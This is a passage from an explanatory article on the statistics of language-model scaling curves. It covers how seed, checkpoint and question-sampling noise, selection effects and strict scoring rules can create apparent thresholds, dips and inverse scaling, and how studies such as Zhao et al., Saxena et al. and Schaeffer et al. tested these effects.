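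These correlations mean that benchmarks with unsteady final checkpoints also tend to vary more between seeds. The two kinds of noise can still differ in size, because the correlation would be perfect even if one were three times the other on every benchmark. Heineman and colleagues also averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before comparing seeds, which removed most of the checkpoint noise from that comparison. A researcher can therefore use checkpoints to tell that a benchmark is noisy, but needs a second training run to get an error bar for the variation between seeds.

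Checkpoint noise matters because a point on a scaling curve usually comes from the last checkpoint alone. On ARC-Challenge, the last 30 checkpoints of one billion-parameter run covered a range of 1.7 points, so stopping slightly earlier could have moved the plotted point by about as much as many reported dips. Error bars based on the number of questions may not reflect this noise. Heineman and colleagues name BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, as a benchmark with little noise from its questions but large swings between checkpoints. Averaging the last few checkpoints takes little extra computation and reduces those swings, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck on the whole run.

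### Runs that either learn a skill or fail

A standard deviation is less informative when runs don't scatter around one typical value. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned existing models to reason in Greek, which means they trained the models further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 76.4 and 68.7. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, and their quoted sampling error is ±3.4. If the ±3.4 is a 95% half-width, the standard error is 1.7, and the variation between seeds was about two and a half times the variation expected from the choice of questions.

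Two of these three runs scored within 0.2 points of each other. The third did much worse on logic problems and failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the third run reflects an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation between runs, but three runs are too few to tell how often it happens.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough networks of each size to see the whole distribution of scores. They used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and two artificial tasks, adding long numbers and counting from one number to another. For addition, they trained the networks on sums of length up to 35 and tested them on length 40. For counting, they trained on sequences of length up to 30 and tested on length 60. They varied the size of the networks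 by changing either the number of layers (depth) or the number of attention heads per layer (width). An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the network uses at each step. At every size, they trained 200 networks on addition or 250 on counting.

At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some networks handling the longer sums well, others failing, and few in between. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at one size. The average score, the share of successful runs and the average score among successful runs changed more gradually.

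To imitate ordinary scaling plots, Zhao and colleagues drew each curve through runs with the same seed number. Networks of different sizes have different weights to initialise, so sharing a seed number doesn't link the runs in any meaningful way. Each curve is in effect a random choice of one run per size, as are most published scaling curves. On the counting task, one seed gave a flat stretch and then a sudden jump, while another gave a nearly straight rise. They chose these two seeds as the extremes among 250, so the examples show that both shapes can occur but not how common they are.

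The tasks also had a real threshold. Single-layer networks of any width always failed on the longer counting sequences, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers or two heads, and the results split abruptly into two groups. Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs still failed at that size, so a plot with one run per size would usually have placed the jump too late. The plain-language summary published with *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* states that the switch "isn't really sudden at all", which fits the gradual rise in the share of successful runs but not the abrupt appearance of the first ones.

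### Eighty versions of a real language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the whole model further. The training data mixed news text with practice questions for MMLU. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights each time.

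When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. At 10%, they split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above the guessing level. Guessing on a test with four options gives about 25%, so a model that scored near 0% was not producing valid answers. The split was therefore mainly between models that had relearned the answer format and models that had not. Only the better models in the upper group showed knowledge of the subjects.

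A right-or-wrong score can exaggerate such a split, so Zhao and colleagues also examined the loss, which changes continuously. The MMLU loss still formed separate clusters. The distribution of general training loss across the same 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so the runs were similar as language models but differed on this particular skill. For the addition task, Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss on each example's worst-predicted token, and the runs still fell into two groups.

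They tested for the clusters with Hartigan's dip test. The test starts from the cumulative distribution of the results, which gives the share of runs at or below each value, and finds the closest curve from a single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest gap between the two curves. Even data from a single-peaked distribution have a small dip by chance. For the MMLU loss at the 10% mixture, though, a single-peaked distribution would produce a dip as large as the observed one less than 0.1% of the time (p < 0.001). This is good evidence for more than one peak, although the test does not identify how many there are or what causes them.

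The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was more reliable. At the same 10% mixture, its versions consistently scored around or above the guessing level. But Zhao and colleagues trained them for five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller model, so size may not be the only reason. More generally, the results are limited because all versions of a model started with lower layers from the same original training run. Relearning a skill after damage to the top layers may be more or less variable than learning it from scratch.

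A third experiment avoided that problem by training small models from scratch on English grammar, again with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. Test sentences then showed which rule each model had learned. Three-layer models clustered around 70% correct, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Someone who trained one model of each size could therefore have seen the score fall from 70% to 0% and reported inverse scaling, even though most of the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

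### A U-shape in the average

On the counting task, with depth fixed at four layers, the average accuracy of the 250 networks fell as width increased and then rose again. This U-shaped curve was not due to a lucky choice of runs. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it reached at least 50% accuracy, and among successful runs, accuracy improved steadily with width. The U shape came from the share of runs that succeeded, which fell and then recovered.

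They conclude that the U-shape in the average is an artifact of the success probability, but the dip is still a real effect of scale on the outcome of training. With 250 runs per size, the standard error of the success rate is at most about 3 points. The dip matters to a team about to train one network at the bottom of the U, which should expect a lower score than a narrower network would get. It is not evidence that wider networks are less able to represent the solution, since those that find it do better. "Performance gets worse with size" could mean that training succeeds less often or that the networks are less able to represent the solution, and only repeated runs can separate the two.

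### When training reaches the skill

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in fully pretrained language models. They tested Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, on simple skills such as repeating a sequence from earlier in the text. They counted a model as having a skill if its top prediction at the end of training was the correct next token. They then searched the saved checkpoints to find when this first happened.

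Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the sequence, while others of the same size did. All ten runs at 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten at 410 million. The runs that learned the skill did so at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

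This may explain why the share of successful runs can grow gradually with model size. The step at which a model acquires the skill varies randomly from run to run, but training stops at a fixed step. If larger models tend to acquire the skill sooner, more of them do so before training ends. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. They took the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. The earlier checkpoint then showed most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that those patterns were what it lacked.

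The study is limited by its small models, all under half a billion parameters, and by its use of a single prompt for each main test. A model can only pass or fail a single prompt, so the final results had to fall into two groups. The evidence for a real jump is instead the sudden rise in probability. When Baherwani and colleagues tried other prompts for the same skill, the jumps came at different times. The score on a benchmark with many prompts could therefore rise gradually even if performance on each prompt jumped.

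The same averaging explains how these results fit with the small differences between the 7-billion models. If half of all runs learn a skill that moves a score by 60 points, the standard deviation between runs is 30 points. A benchmark that averages 100 such skills, each learned or missed independently, has a standard deviation of only 3 points. Large jumps from training luck are therefore most likely on tests that depend on one skill.

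### Five sizes, one run each

Average scores can rise steadily with model size even when the outcomes of individual runs are bimodal. Suppose a run scores 80% if it learns a skill and 20% if it doesn't, and the probability of learning it is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five increasing model sizes. The average scores are then 26%, 38%, 50%, 62% and 74%, an increase of 12 points at each step.

Now train one model at each size. Every point on the plot is either 20% or 80%, which gives 32 possible curves. If the runs are independent, the probability of each curve is the product of five numbers. A jump between the second and third sizes, for example, requires two failures followed by three successes:

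0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.198.

A jump between the third and fourth sizes is equally likely, and a jump at either end of the range has a probability of 0.085. Adding these four gives 0.567. Sorting all 32 curves by shape gives:

| Shape of the single-run curve | Probability |
|---|---|
| One clean jump upwards | 56.7% |
| Jump, dip and recovery | 24.3% |
| U-shape | 7.1% |
| Inverted U | 7.1% |
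| Flat | 1.9% |
| Other curves with a reversal | 2.9% |

So 57% of teams would see a perfect threshold, 41% would see the score fall at least once as the model grew, and none could see the straight line. The position of the threshold would vary from team to team, and each team could attribute the disagreement to differences in data or architecture.

A test with more questions would not help these teams. With 1,000 questions, a score of 20% or 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so every 60-point jump or dip would be far outside the error bars. Each team would correctly conclude that its own models differed, but would be mistaken about how model size affected the scores.

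Repeating the runs a few times may not reveal the noise. With three runs at the second size, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three fail. The team would then see three nearly identical scores and conclude that training-run noise was negligible. Ten runs at each size would usually reveal the two groups. Even then, the third size would have a lower average than the second about 12% of the time, although its true average is 12 points higher.

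The noise in this example also depends on scale. The variance between runs is 60²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a run succeeds, so it is greatest when half the runs succeed. The standard deviation is 30 points at the middle size and 18 at the smallest and largest sizes. Error bars measured on the smallest models, which take the least compute to retrain, would therefore be too narrow in the middle of the curve.

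Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, found a similar peak in a different setting. They trained small networks to predict numerical quantities and measured how the error score varied over 50 repetitions, each with a fresh sample of training data. For some methods, the variance peaked at an intermediate training-set size instead of falling steadily as the set grew. In the worst case, on data about bicycle rentals in Seoul, a single run landed within 10% of the average only 5.9% of the time. On another dataset, the peak stayed at 500 training examples with 20, 30 or 50 repetitions, so it was unlikely to be a fluke. Other methods showed no such peak on the same data, so a researcher cannot assume either pattern without repeating runs at several points along the curve.

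## How often does noise alone draw a threshold or a U-shape?

Suppose four models of increasing size are equally good at a task, so the true scaling curve is flat. Noise will still make their scores differ. If the errors are interchangeable, meaning that they behave the same way for every model, all orderings of the four scores are equally likely. Ignoring ties, there are 24 orderings. Six fall and then rise, which makes a U. Another six make an inverted U, one rises throughout, one falls throughout, and ten zigzag. A flat curve measured at four sizes therefore looks like a U a quarter of the time.

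A longer test makes an accidental U shallower but no less likely. The errors don't have to be independent for these odds to hold, since an error that all four scores share leaves their order unchanged.

The count for any number of sizes K follows from the lowest score, which sits at the bottom of the U. Each of the other K − 1 scores can go to its left or its right, and the order on each side is then fixed, falling on the left and rising on the right. That gives 2^(K−1) arrangements. In two of them all the scores are on one side, so the number of U-shapes is

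2^(K−1) − 2 out of K!.

Inverted Us are equally common:

| Sizes | Orderings | U-shape | Inverted U | Steady rise or fall | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 24 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 120 | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1.7% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 720 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 91.4% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.3% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 99.4% |

Noise around a flat line can therefore easily produce a U across three or four sizes, but it rarely produces a clean U across eight. A dip somewhere along the curve is much weaker evidence of a real effect, because noise often causes one. Among any three neighbouring scores, the middle one is the highest or lowest in four of the six possible orderings, so a flat curve with eight sizes changes direction four times on average.

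These accidental shapes can also be large. On 100 questions, with scores near 50% and independent errors, the best and worst of five equally capable models differ by about 12 points on average. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they share the same questions, the average gap is still about 8 points. The largest model gets the highest score one time in five, and a plot that shows only the largest model doing well is easy to read as a threshold.

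### Reversals on a steadily rising curve

Most scaling curves are not flat. Suppose six models have true scores near 50% that rise by exactly 3 points at each step, and each model answers 300 questions. With independent errors, the difference between two neighbouring models' scores has a standard error of 4.1 points. The true step is 0.73 standard errors, so the larger model has about a 0.23 probability of scoring lower. Over five steps, this happens 1.2 times on average, and at least 73% of such plots contain one or more drops.

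The same noise can make a steady climb look like a threshold. In this example, the largest of the five observed steps averages about 8 points, although every true step is 3 points. The smallest step is typically a drop of about 2 points.

The probability of a reversal depends on the true step and the length of the test:

| Questions | True step of 1 point | True step of 3 points | True step of 5 points |
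|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 34% | 24% |
| 300 | 40% | 23% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 16% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If the errors of neighbouring models have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a reversal between neighbours falls from 23% to 15%, and the average number of reversals across six sizes falls from 1.2 to 0.7. Training-run noise raises the chance again.

Adding more sizes within the same range improves the estimate of the overall trend, but it also produces more reversals because each true step is smaller. With 11 sizes instead of six, each step is 1.5 points and has a 36% chance of reversing, so the plot contains 3.6 reversals on average.

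Lourie, Hu and Cho report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that only 39% of tasks improved smoothly with scale. They warn that a predictable curve in one experimental setup does not guarantee one in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites the 39% as evidence that performance on individual tasks is hard to predict from scale. That reading is fair for forecasting, but the other 61% does not measure how often true curves bend, since some steadily rising curves would look irregular on tests of this length. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their claim to current practice and allow that better measurement might remove some of the difficulties.

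### Linearity and breakthroughness

BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models, came with two formulas for describing a scaling curve. Both start from the overall change I, which is the highest score minus the lowest. I is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score does, and negative otherwise. If d₁, d₂, … are the changes between neighbouring sizes, then

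linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²).

On a straight line, all the changes are equal and both measures equal the number of steps. A single large jump raises the mean of the squared changes much more than their median, so the curve has low linearity and high breakthroughness.

Suppose five models score 25, 26, 25, 26 and 31 on 100 questions. The changes are 1, −1, 1 and 5, and their squares have a median of 1 and a mean of 7. The overall change is 6, so breakthroughness is 6/√1, or 6, compared with 4 for a perfect straight line. Linearity is 6/√7, or about 2.3. These measures class the curve as a breakthrough, but the final jump of 5 points is only 0.8 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. Two equally good models would often differ by that much.

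The formulas miss this because they use neither the number of questions nor the size of the jump. Scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.1 and 25.6 also have a breakthroughness of 6. If the first four scores are all 25 and the last is 26, the median squared change is zero, so the formula divides by zero and one extra correct answer can make breakthroughness infinite.

Both measures describe the plotted points and can help sort many curves. Zhao and colleagues used them to find the most abrupt and the most linear of their 250 seeds on the counting task. The jumps there were real differences between trained networks, caused by luck in training. But on a short test, a high breakthroughness may not reflect any difference between the models.

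### The search for a striking curve

The probabilities so far apply to one curve that a researcher chose in advance, not to the most striking of many. If five equally good models took 200 tests, noise alone would produce about 23 clean U-shapes and 23 inverted Us, any of which would look convincing on its own.

Choosing which results to report can support almost any conclusion. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) cites research on time-series forecasting in which the vast majority of methods could each be made to look like the best by choosing which datasets to report.

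Significance tests have the same problem. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level gives a positive result one time in 20. Across 20 independent tests of this kind, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests m and accepts only p-values below 0.05/m. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, but it misses many real effects when m is large.

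The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no higher than 0.05k/m, and accepts the first k results. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, with the other five above 0.2. Five results are significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three because 0.012 is below the third limit of 0.015 and no later p-value is below its own limit.

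With either method, m has to include every comparison the researcher looked at. If someone examined 200 curves, correcting for only the ten in the paper does little.

A correction deals with false positives, but it does not fix the size of the effects that pass. The curve with the deepest dip is likely to combine a real change with bad luck, and the luck won't repeat on new questions. Suppose that across many tasks the true change between two sizes averages a gain of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points between tasks, and that the noise in each measured change has a standard deviation of 4.1. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate for a task that showed a fall of 8 points is

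3 + [3²/(3² + 4.1²)] × (−8 − 3) ≈ −0.8.

A retest should therefore show a fall of about 1 point instead of 8. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because the researcher picked an extreme measurement, even if that measurement was made correctly.

### Inverse scaling in vision-language models

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, searched for inverse scaling in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions, divided into subtasks such as organic chemistry and jigsaw puzzles. For each pair of models in a family, they counted the questions that only the smaller model answered correctly and subtracted those that only the larger one did. They reported inverse scaling on a subtask if it had at least 20 questions and the difference was at least five.

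This rule works very differently on short and long subtasks. A lead of five questions is 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 questions but less than half a point on one with 1,109.

When they compared only the smallest and largest models of three families, across 222 subtasks, 9 of 666 comparisons met the rule. If the two models in a comparison were equally good, each question on which they disagreed would be a coin toss. The smaller model would then lead by at least five questions with a probability of 5% if they disagreed on 10 questions, 21% if they disagreed on 25 and 24% if they disagreed on 50. Over 666 comparisons, chance alone would produce about 36 to 160 cases. The observed nine are far fewer because the largest models really are better on most subtasks.

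A fairer null model allows for that improvement. If every subtask had 100 questions, the models disagreed on about 30 of them, and the larger model was truly better by 7 or 8 points, noise would produce between 7 and 11 cases. Overall gains on most of the benchmarks were larger than this, but they varied between subtasks, so the count of nine can't show whether any of the reversals is real. The individual results are more informative. The last column of this table gives the probability of a split at least this favourable to the smaller model if the two were equally good:

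| Family | Subtask | Questions | Only smaller model right | Only larger model right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Basic economic principles | 71 | 31 | 3 | 0.0000004 |
| Qwen3-VL | Autonomous driving | 100 | 23 | 4 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 | Particle motion and energy | 41 | 19 | 5 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-VL | Scene | 400 | 20 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 | Multi-view reasoning | 133 | 9 | 2 | 0.03 |
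| Qwen3-VL | Multi-view reasoning | 133 | 35 | 22 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 | Magnets | 110 | 36 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 | Medical understanding | 100 | 20 | 13 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL | Visual illusion | 79 | 22 | 16 | 0.21 |

After correction for 666 comparisons, only the result on economic principles remains significant. The result on autonomous driving narrowly misses the Benjamini–Hochberg limit. So there is good evidence for one reversal between the smallest and largest models, suggestive evidence for one or two more, and little for the rest.

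The paper's main count covers every pair within each family, giving 10,434 comparisons and 375 cases. Saxena and colleagues disclose the selection, call their p-values exploratory, and report several corrections. Without correction, 133 of the 375 cases are significant at the 5% level. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction over the 375 cases leaves 54, and one over all 10,434 comparisons leaves 16. The last figure is the relevant one because the 375 cases were found by searching all 10,434 comparisons. None of the 183 cases with a lead of five to seven questions remains significant after either correction. In the other direction, the larger model is significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

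The 16 are not independent. In four of them, the same InternVL model with 30 billion parameters did worse than four smaller ones at detecting forged images. That model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is debatable whether it counts as the larger model in all four pairs.

#### A retest hidden in the data

MMMU, one of the benchmarks in the study, has two separate sets of university-level questions, so a pattern found in one set can be checked on new questions in the other. On the smaller set's 29 questions about mechanics of materials, the eight InternVL models, from smallest to largest, scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such a curve reflects qualitatively different strengths at different sizes. The score falls 34.5 points at the end because the second-largest model correctly answered ten questions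 that the largest missed, and the largest answered none that the second-largest missed. If the two models were equally good, the probability of all ten differences favoring the second-largest would be about 0.001.

None of the 28 pairs of InternVL models met the rule for inverse scaling on the larger set, which has 364 questions on the same subject. The largest model was therefore at most four questions, or 1.1 points, behind the second-largest. Similarly, in music, the score fell by 22.9 points between the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 35 questions, but by only 3.3 points on 334. Both falls were much smaller in the larger set, as regression to the mean predicts.

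Saxena and colleagues also cite replication across families as evidence, since 13 subtasks had at least one case in three or more of the four families. Their tables list cases on 76 subtasks for InternVL, 54 for Qwen, 21 for Gemma and 20 for Molmo. If these were spread independently across the 222 subtasks, about four subtasks would appear in three or more families, well below the 13 observed. Some of the excess may come from subtasks where any two models often disagree or where scale helps little, since a lead of five questions is easier to reach there by chance in every family. Even so, the overlap is better evidence that some subtasks are unusual than the total of 375 cases is.

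### Selecting and testing on the same answers

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, searched for inverse scaling in individual problems. He gave 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models and recorded one answer per model and problem. He classified a problem as inverse if the accuracy of models with up to 10 billion parameters was over 5 percentage points higher than that of models with at least 70 billion. He excluded problems that at least 90% of the models got right, or that at least 90% got wrong. He found 115 inverse problems (7.7%), with an average gap of 28.4 points.

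Hakim then tested whether small models did better on these 115 problems, and reported p-values below 0.001 on all five benchmarks. But he ran the tests on the same answers he had used to select the problems. He had chosen problems where small models scored higher, so they were bound to score higher in the tests. He also takes the fact that all 115 gaps favour small models as a sign of systematic degradation, although the selection rule guarantees it.

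Selection alone could create a large gap between small and large models. Hakim reports comparing 10 small models with 11 large ones. Suppose every model had a 70% chance of solving a problem, whatever its size. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on one problem would have a standard error of about 20 points, four times the 5-point threshold. Around 40% of problems would pass the threshold by chance, and their average gap would be about 19 points. If large models instead had an 85% chance on every problem, about 15% of problems would still look inverse. Real problems vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a rate of 7.7% could arise even if small models were not truly better on any problem.

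The noise may be even larger, because Hakim's list of models contains only four with 70 billion parameters or more, not 11. With four models, one wrong answer changes the group's accuracy on a problem by 25 percentage points.

The paper's main claim is that large models fail on these problems because they write too much. Hakim gave the 115 problems to seven models again, telling them to answer briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points from 84.4%. This is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks, because regression to the mean predicts changes in the same directions. Large models had done unusually badly on these problems and small models unusually well, partly by luck. Most of the lucky and unlucky answers would recur under the original prompt at temperature 0, but any new prompt would change some of them.

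A third prompt, which asked for the answer alone, fits this account. The large models scored 61.7%, an improvement of 21.5 points, and the remaining gap of 7.8 points implies that the small models fell by about 15. Removing all reasoning may also have hurt the small models, so the result doesn't prove that regression caused the change. Hakim adds a second layer of selection by choosing large models partly for their stronger tendency to overthink, so he calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of those four models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are also below his cutoff for large models.

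Short answers may still help large models. Under the brief prompt, large models gained much more than small models lost, and regression to the mean alone would not necessarily produce that difference. But Hakim ran the new prompts only on the 115 selected problems. Running them on all 1,485 would show whether brevity helps large models in general, and testing a neutral rewording would show how much of the improvement comes from changing the prompt at all. He could also have selected problems using half of the models in each size group and measured the gap using the other half.

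### Measuring the null with an unchanged model

The calculations in this section assume simple noise, such as independent coin tosses. Real tests can have other sources of error, and one way to find them is to run the full analysis on models known to be the same.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined how noise alone could affect claims that a language model had improved by training on its own answers. They tested the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with no further training between tests. Each time, the model gave one answer per problem at temperature 0. In the second test, it failed nine problems it had solved in the first and solved six it had failed. An analyst who believed the second test came from a trained model would have concluded that training destroyed more ability than it added.

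Most of these changes came from the server grouping requests into batches, which can slightly alter the computation and change which token is most likely, even at temperature 0. When the server handled up to 64 requests at once, 16 of 200 results changed, compared with 4 when it handled them one at a time. Using the average of 128 sampled answers to decide whether the model could solve each problem reduced the false changes from 15 to 1.

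Xu and colleagues also examined a statistic meant to detect new abilities. It counts the problems that a trained model solves at least once after the original model failed them in all 128 attempts. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model, run again without training, solved 7 of 25 such problems, a false rate of 28%. It solved each of the seven only once, by luck, so requiring two correct answers seemed to reduce the false rate to zero.

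That zero was a lucky result. It came from a null model estimated from a single repetition, which is as noisy as any other single measurement. The experiments included 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 110 ordered pairs. Across these pairs, the false rate was 17.6% when one correct answer was required and 5.8% when two were.

Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a test for each problem. They pooled all 11 evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and compared each trained model with it, controlling the false discovery rate across problems. When they held out one evaluation of the untrained model and treated it as a trained model, they found no changes.

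The same check would work for a scaling plot. A researcher could evaluate one model five times, label the results as five sizes and count how often the analysis reports a dip or a threshold. This would reveal answer noise and problems with the software. To include the other sources of noise, the researcher would need a separate sample of questions and a separate training run at the same size for each of the five points.

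## Can a benchmark's floor or scoring rule turn gradual progress into a jump?

A threshold can appear in a scaling plot without any noise if the scoring rule is strict enough. Under exact match, one of the commonest rules, an answer counts only if all of it is correct. Suppose each answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

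| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy per token rises in nearly equal steps, but the benchmark score stays low and then rises sharply. Adding questions to the benchmark would not change this shape. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a score that depends on passing a cutoff can jump even when the underlying quantity changes only in tiny steps. The paper also reports trained models whose scores jumped on tasks with several fields to fill in but improved gradually on tasks with one.

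Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a wider argument on this mechanism. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as a power of its size. If the loss per token is (c/N)^a for a model with N parameters, where c and a are positive constants, the probability of a correct token is exp(−(c/N)^a). The accuracy on answers of L tokens is then

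accuracy = exp(−L(c/N)^a).

The formula assumes independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If errors cluster in the same answers, accuracy is higher than the formula gives.

On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves this curve to the right without making it steeper. If a is 0.5, a ten-token answer needs 100 times the scale of a one-token answer to reach the same score. Rising from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in scale if a is 1, and a 480-fold increase if a is 0.5. Compounding can therefore explain a long flat stretch followed by a rise over a factor of ten or more in scale. It can't explain a rise from 10% to 90% within one doubling, because the loss per token would have to fall 22-fold over that doubling, which is itself an abrupt change.

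The formula does well on the three-digit addition scores, which are 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Fitting the curve to the first two scores gives an *a* of about 0.8 and predicts 72% for the largest model, so the leap from 8% to 80% needs no sudden change in the model. But the prediction is sensitive to the smallest model's score. If the true value behind the 1% were 2%, the prediction would fall to 56%, and if the true value were 0.5%, the prediction would rise to 81%.

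### Scores of zero

Sampling noise can hide progress when success rates are close to zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score exactly zero 37% of the time on 1,000 questions (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 90% of the time on 100 questions. Suppose four models of increasing size have success rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. On 100 questions, there is a 33% chance that the first three all score zero. The plot would then show no ability until the fourth model, even though the true success rate rose a hundredfold across the first three.

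The same issue arises when the test is a few attempts at one problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers a training method that samples eight answers per problem, so the lowest nonzero success rate it can record is 12.5%. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

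A much larger test would replace the zeros with small positive numbers. But on a linear vertical axis, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% still look flat next to 10%, and they form a straight line only if that axis is logarithmic too. Better measurement can therefore disprove the claim that small models lack an ability entirely, but the accuracy curve may still rise steeply.

### How Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument

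Schaeffer and colleagues derived three predictions. A smoother scoring rule should replace the sudden jump with gradual improvement. A test with more questions should show that small models score above zero even under exact match. As answers get longer, exact-match accuracy should fall roughly geometrically, while a score that gives partial credit should fall roughly linearly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether the scoring rule can create an apparent jump, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped past a certain model size. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to insert,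 delete or replace to correct the answer, showed gradual improvement instead. With more test questions, all four models scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the paper predicted.

The extra questions are good evidence that the smaller GPT-3 models scored zero because the original test had too few questions to detect low accuracy. The change of scoring rule is harder to interpret, because a model can reduce its edit distance by giving an answer of the right length or getting the first digit right, without being able to add. The largest model is also 26 times the size of the next largest, so a smooth line through four points can't rule out a sharp change between those two sizes.

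Their survey of BIG-bench covered many more tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics produced thresholds according to the breakthroughness formula. In a separate list that a researcher had compiled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of the thresholds. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability and zero otherwise. This fits the argument, but the 92% is weak evidence unless we know how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If most tasks used them, most thresholds would appear under them whatever the cause.

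Zhao and colleagues cite the survey as showing that 8% of BIG-bench's high-breakthroughness datasets remain emergent. That figure seems to be the remainder after the 92%. The remaining thresholds appeared under other metrics in the survey, several of which can also produce jumps, so the 8% is not evidence that any threshold persists under a smoother score.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created thresholds on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. Networks that classified handwritten characters also showed a jump when success required classifying every image in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a threshold on its own, but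 not that it produced any particular published one.

Schaeffer and colleagues' only direct claim about noise is that researchers searched so many combinations of task, metric and model family that chance alone may have produced some thresholds. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for a few striking thresholds to appear by chance. They did not estimate how many of the reported thresholds arose this way, and they state that language models may have real emergent abilities.

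### Sampling until the model succeeds

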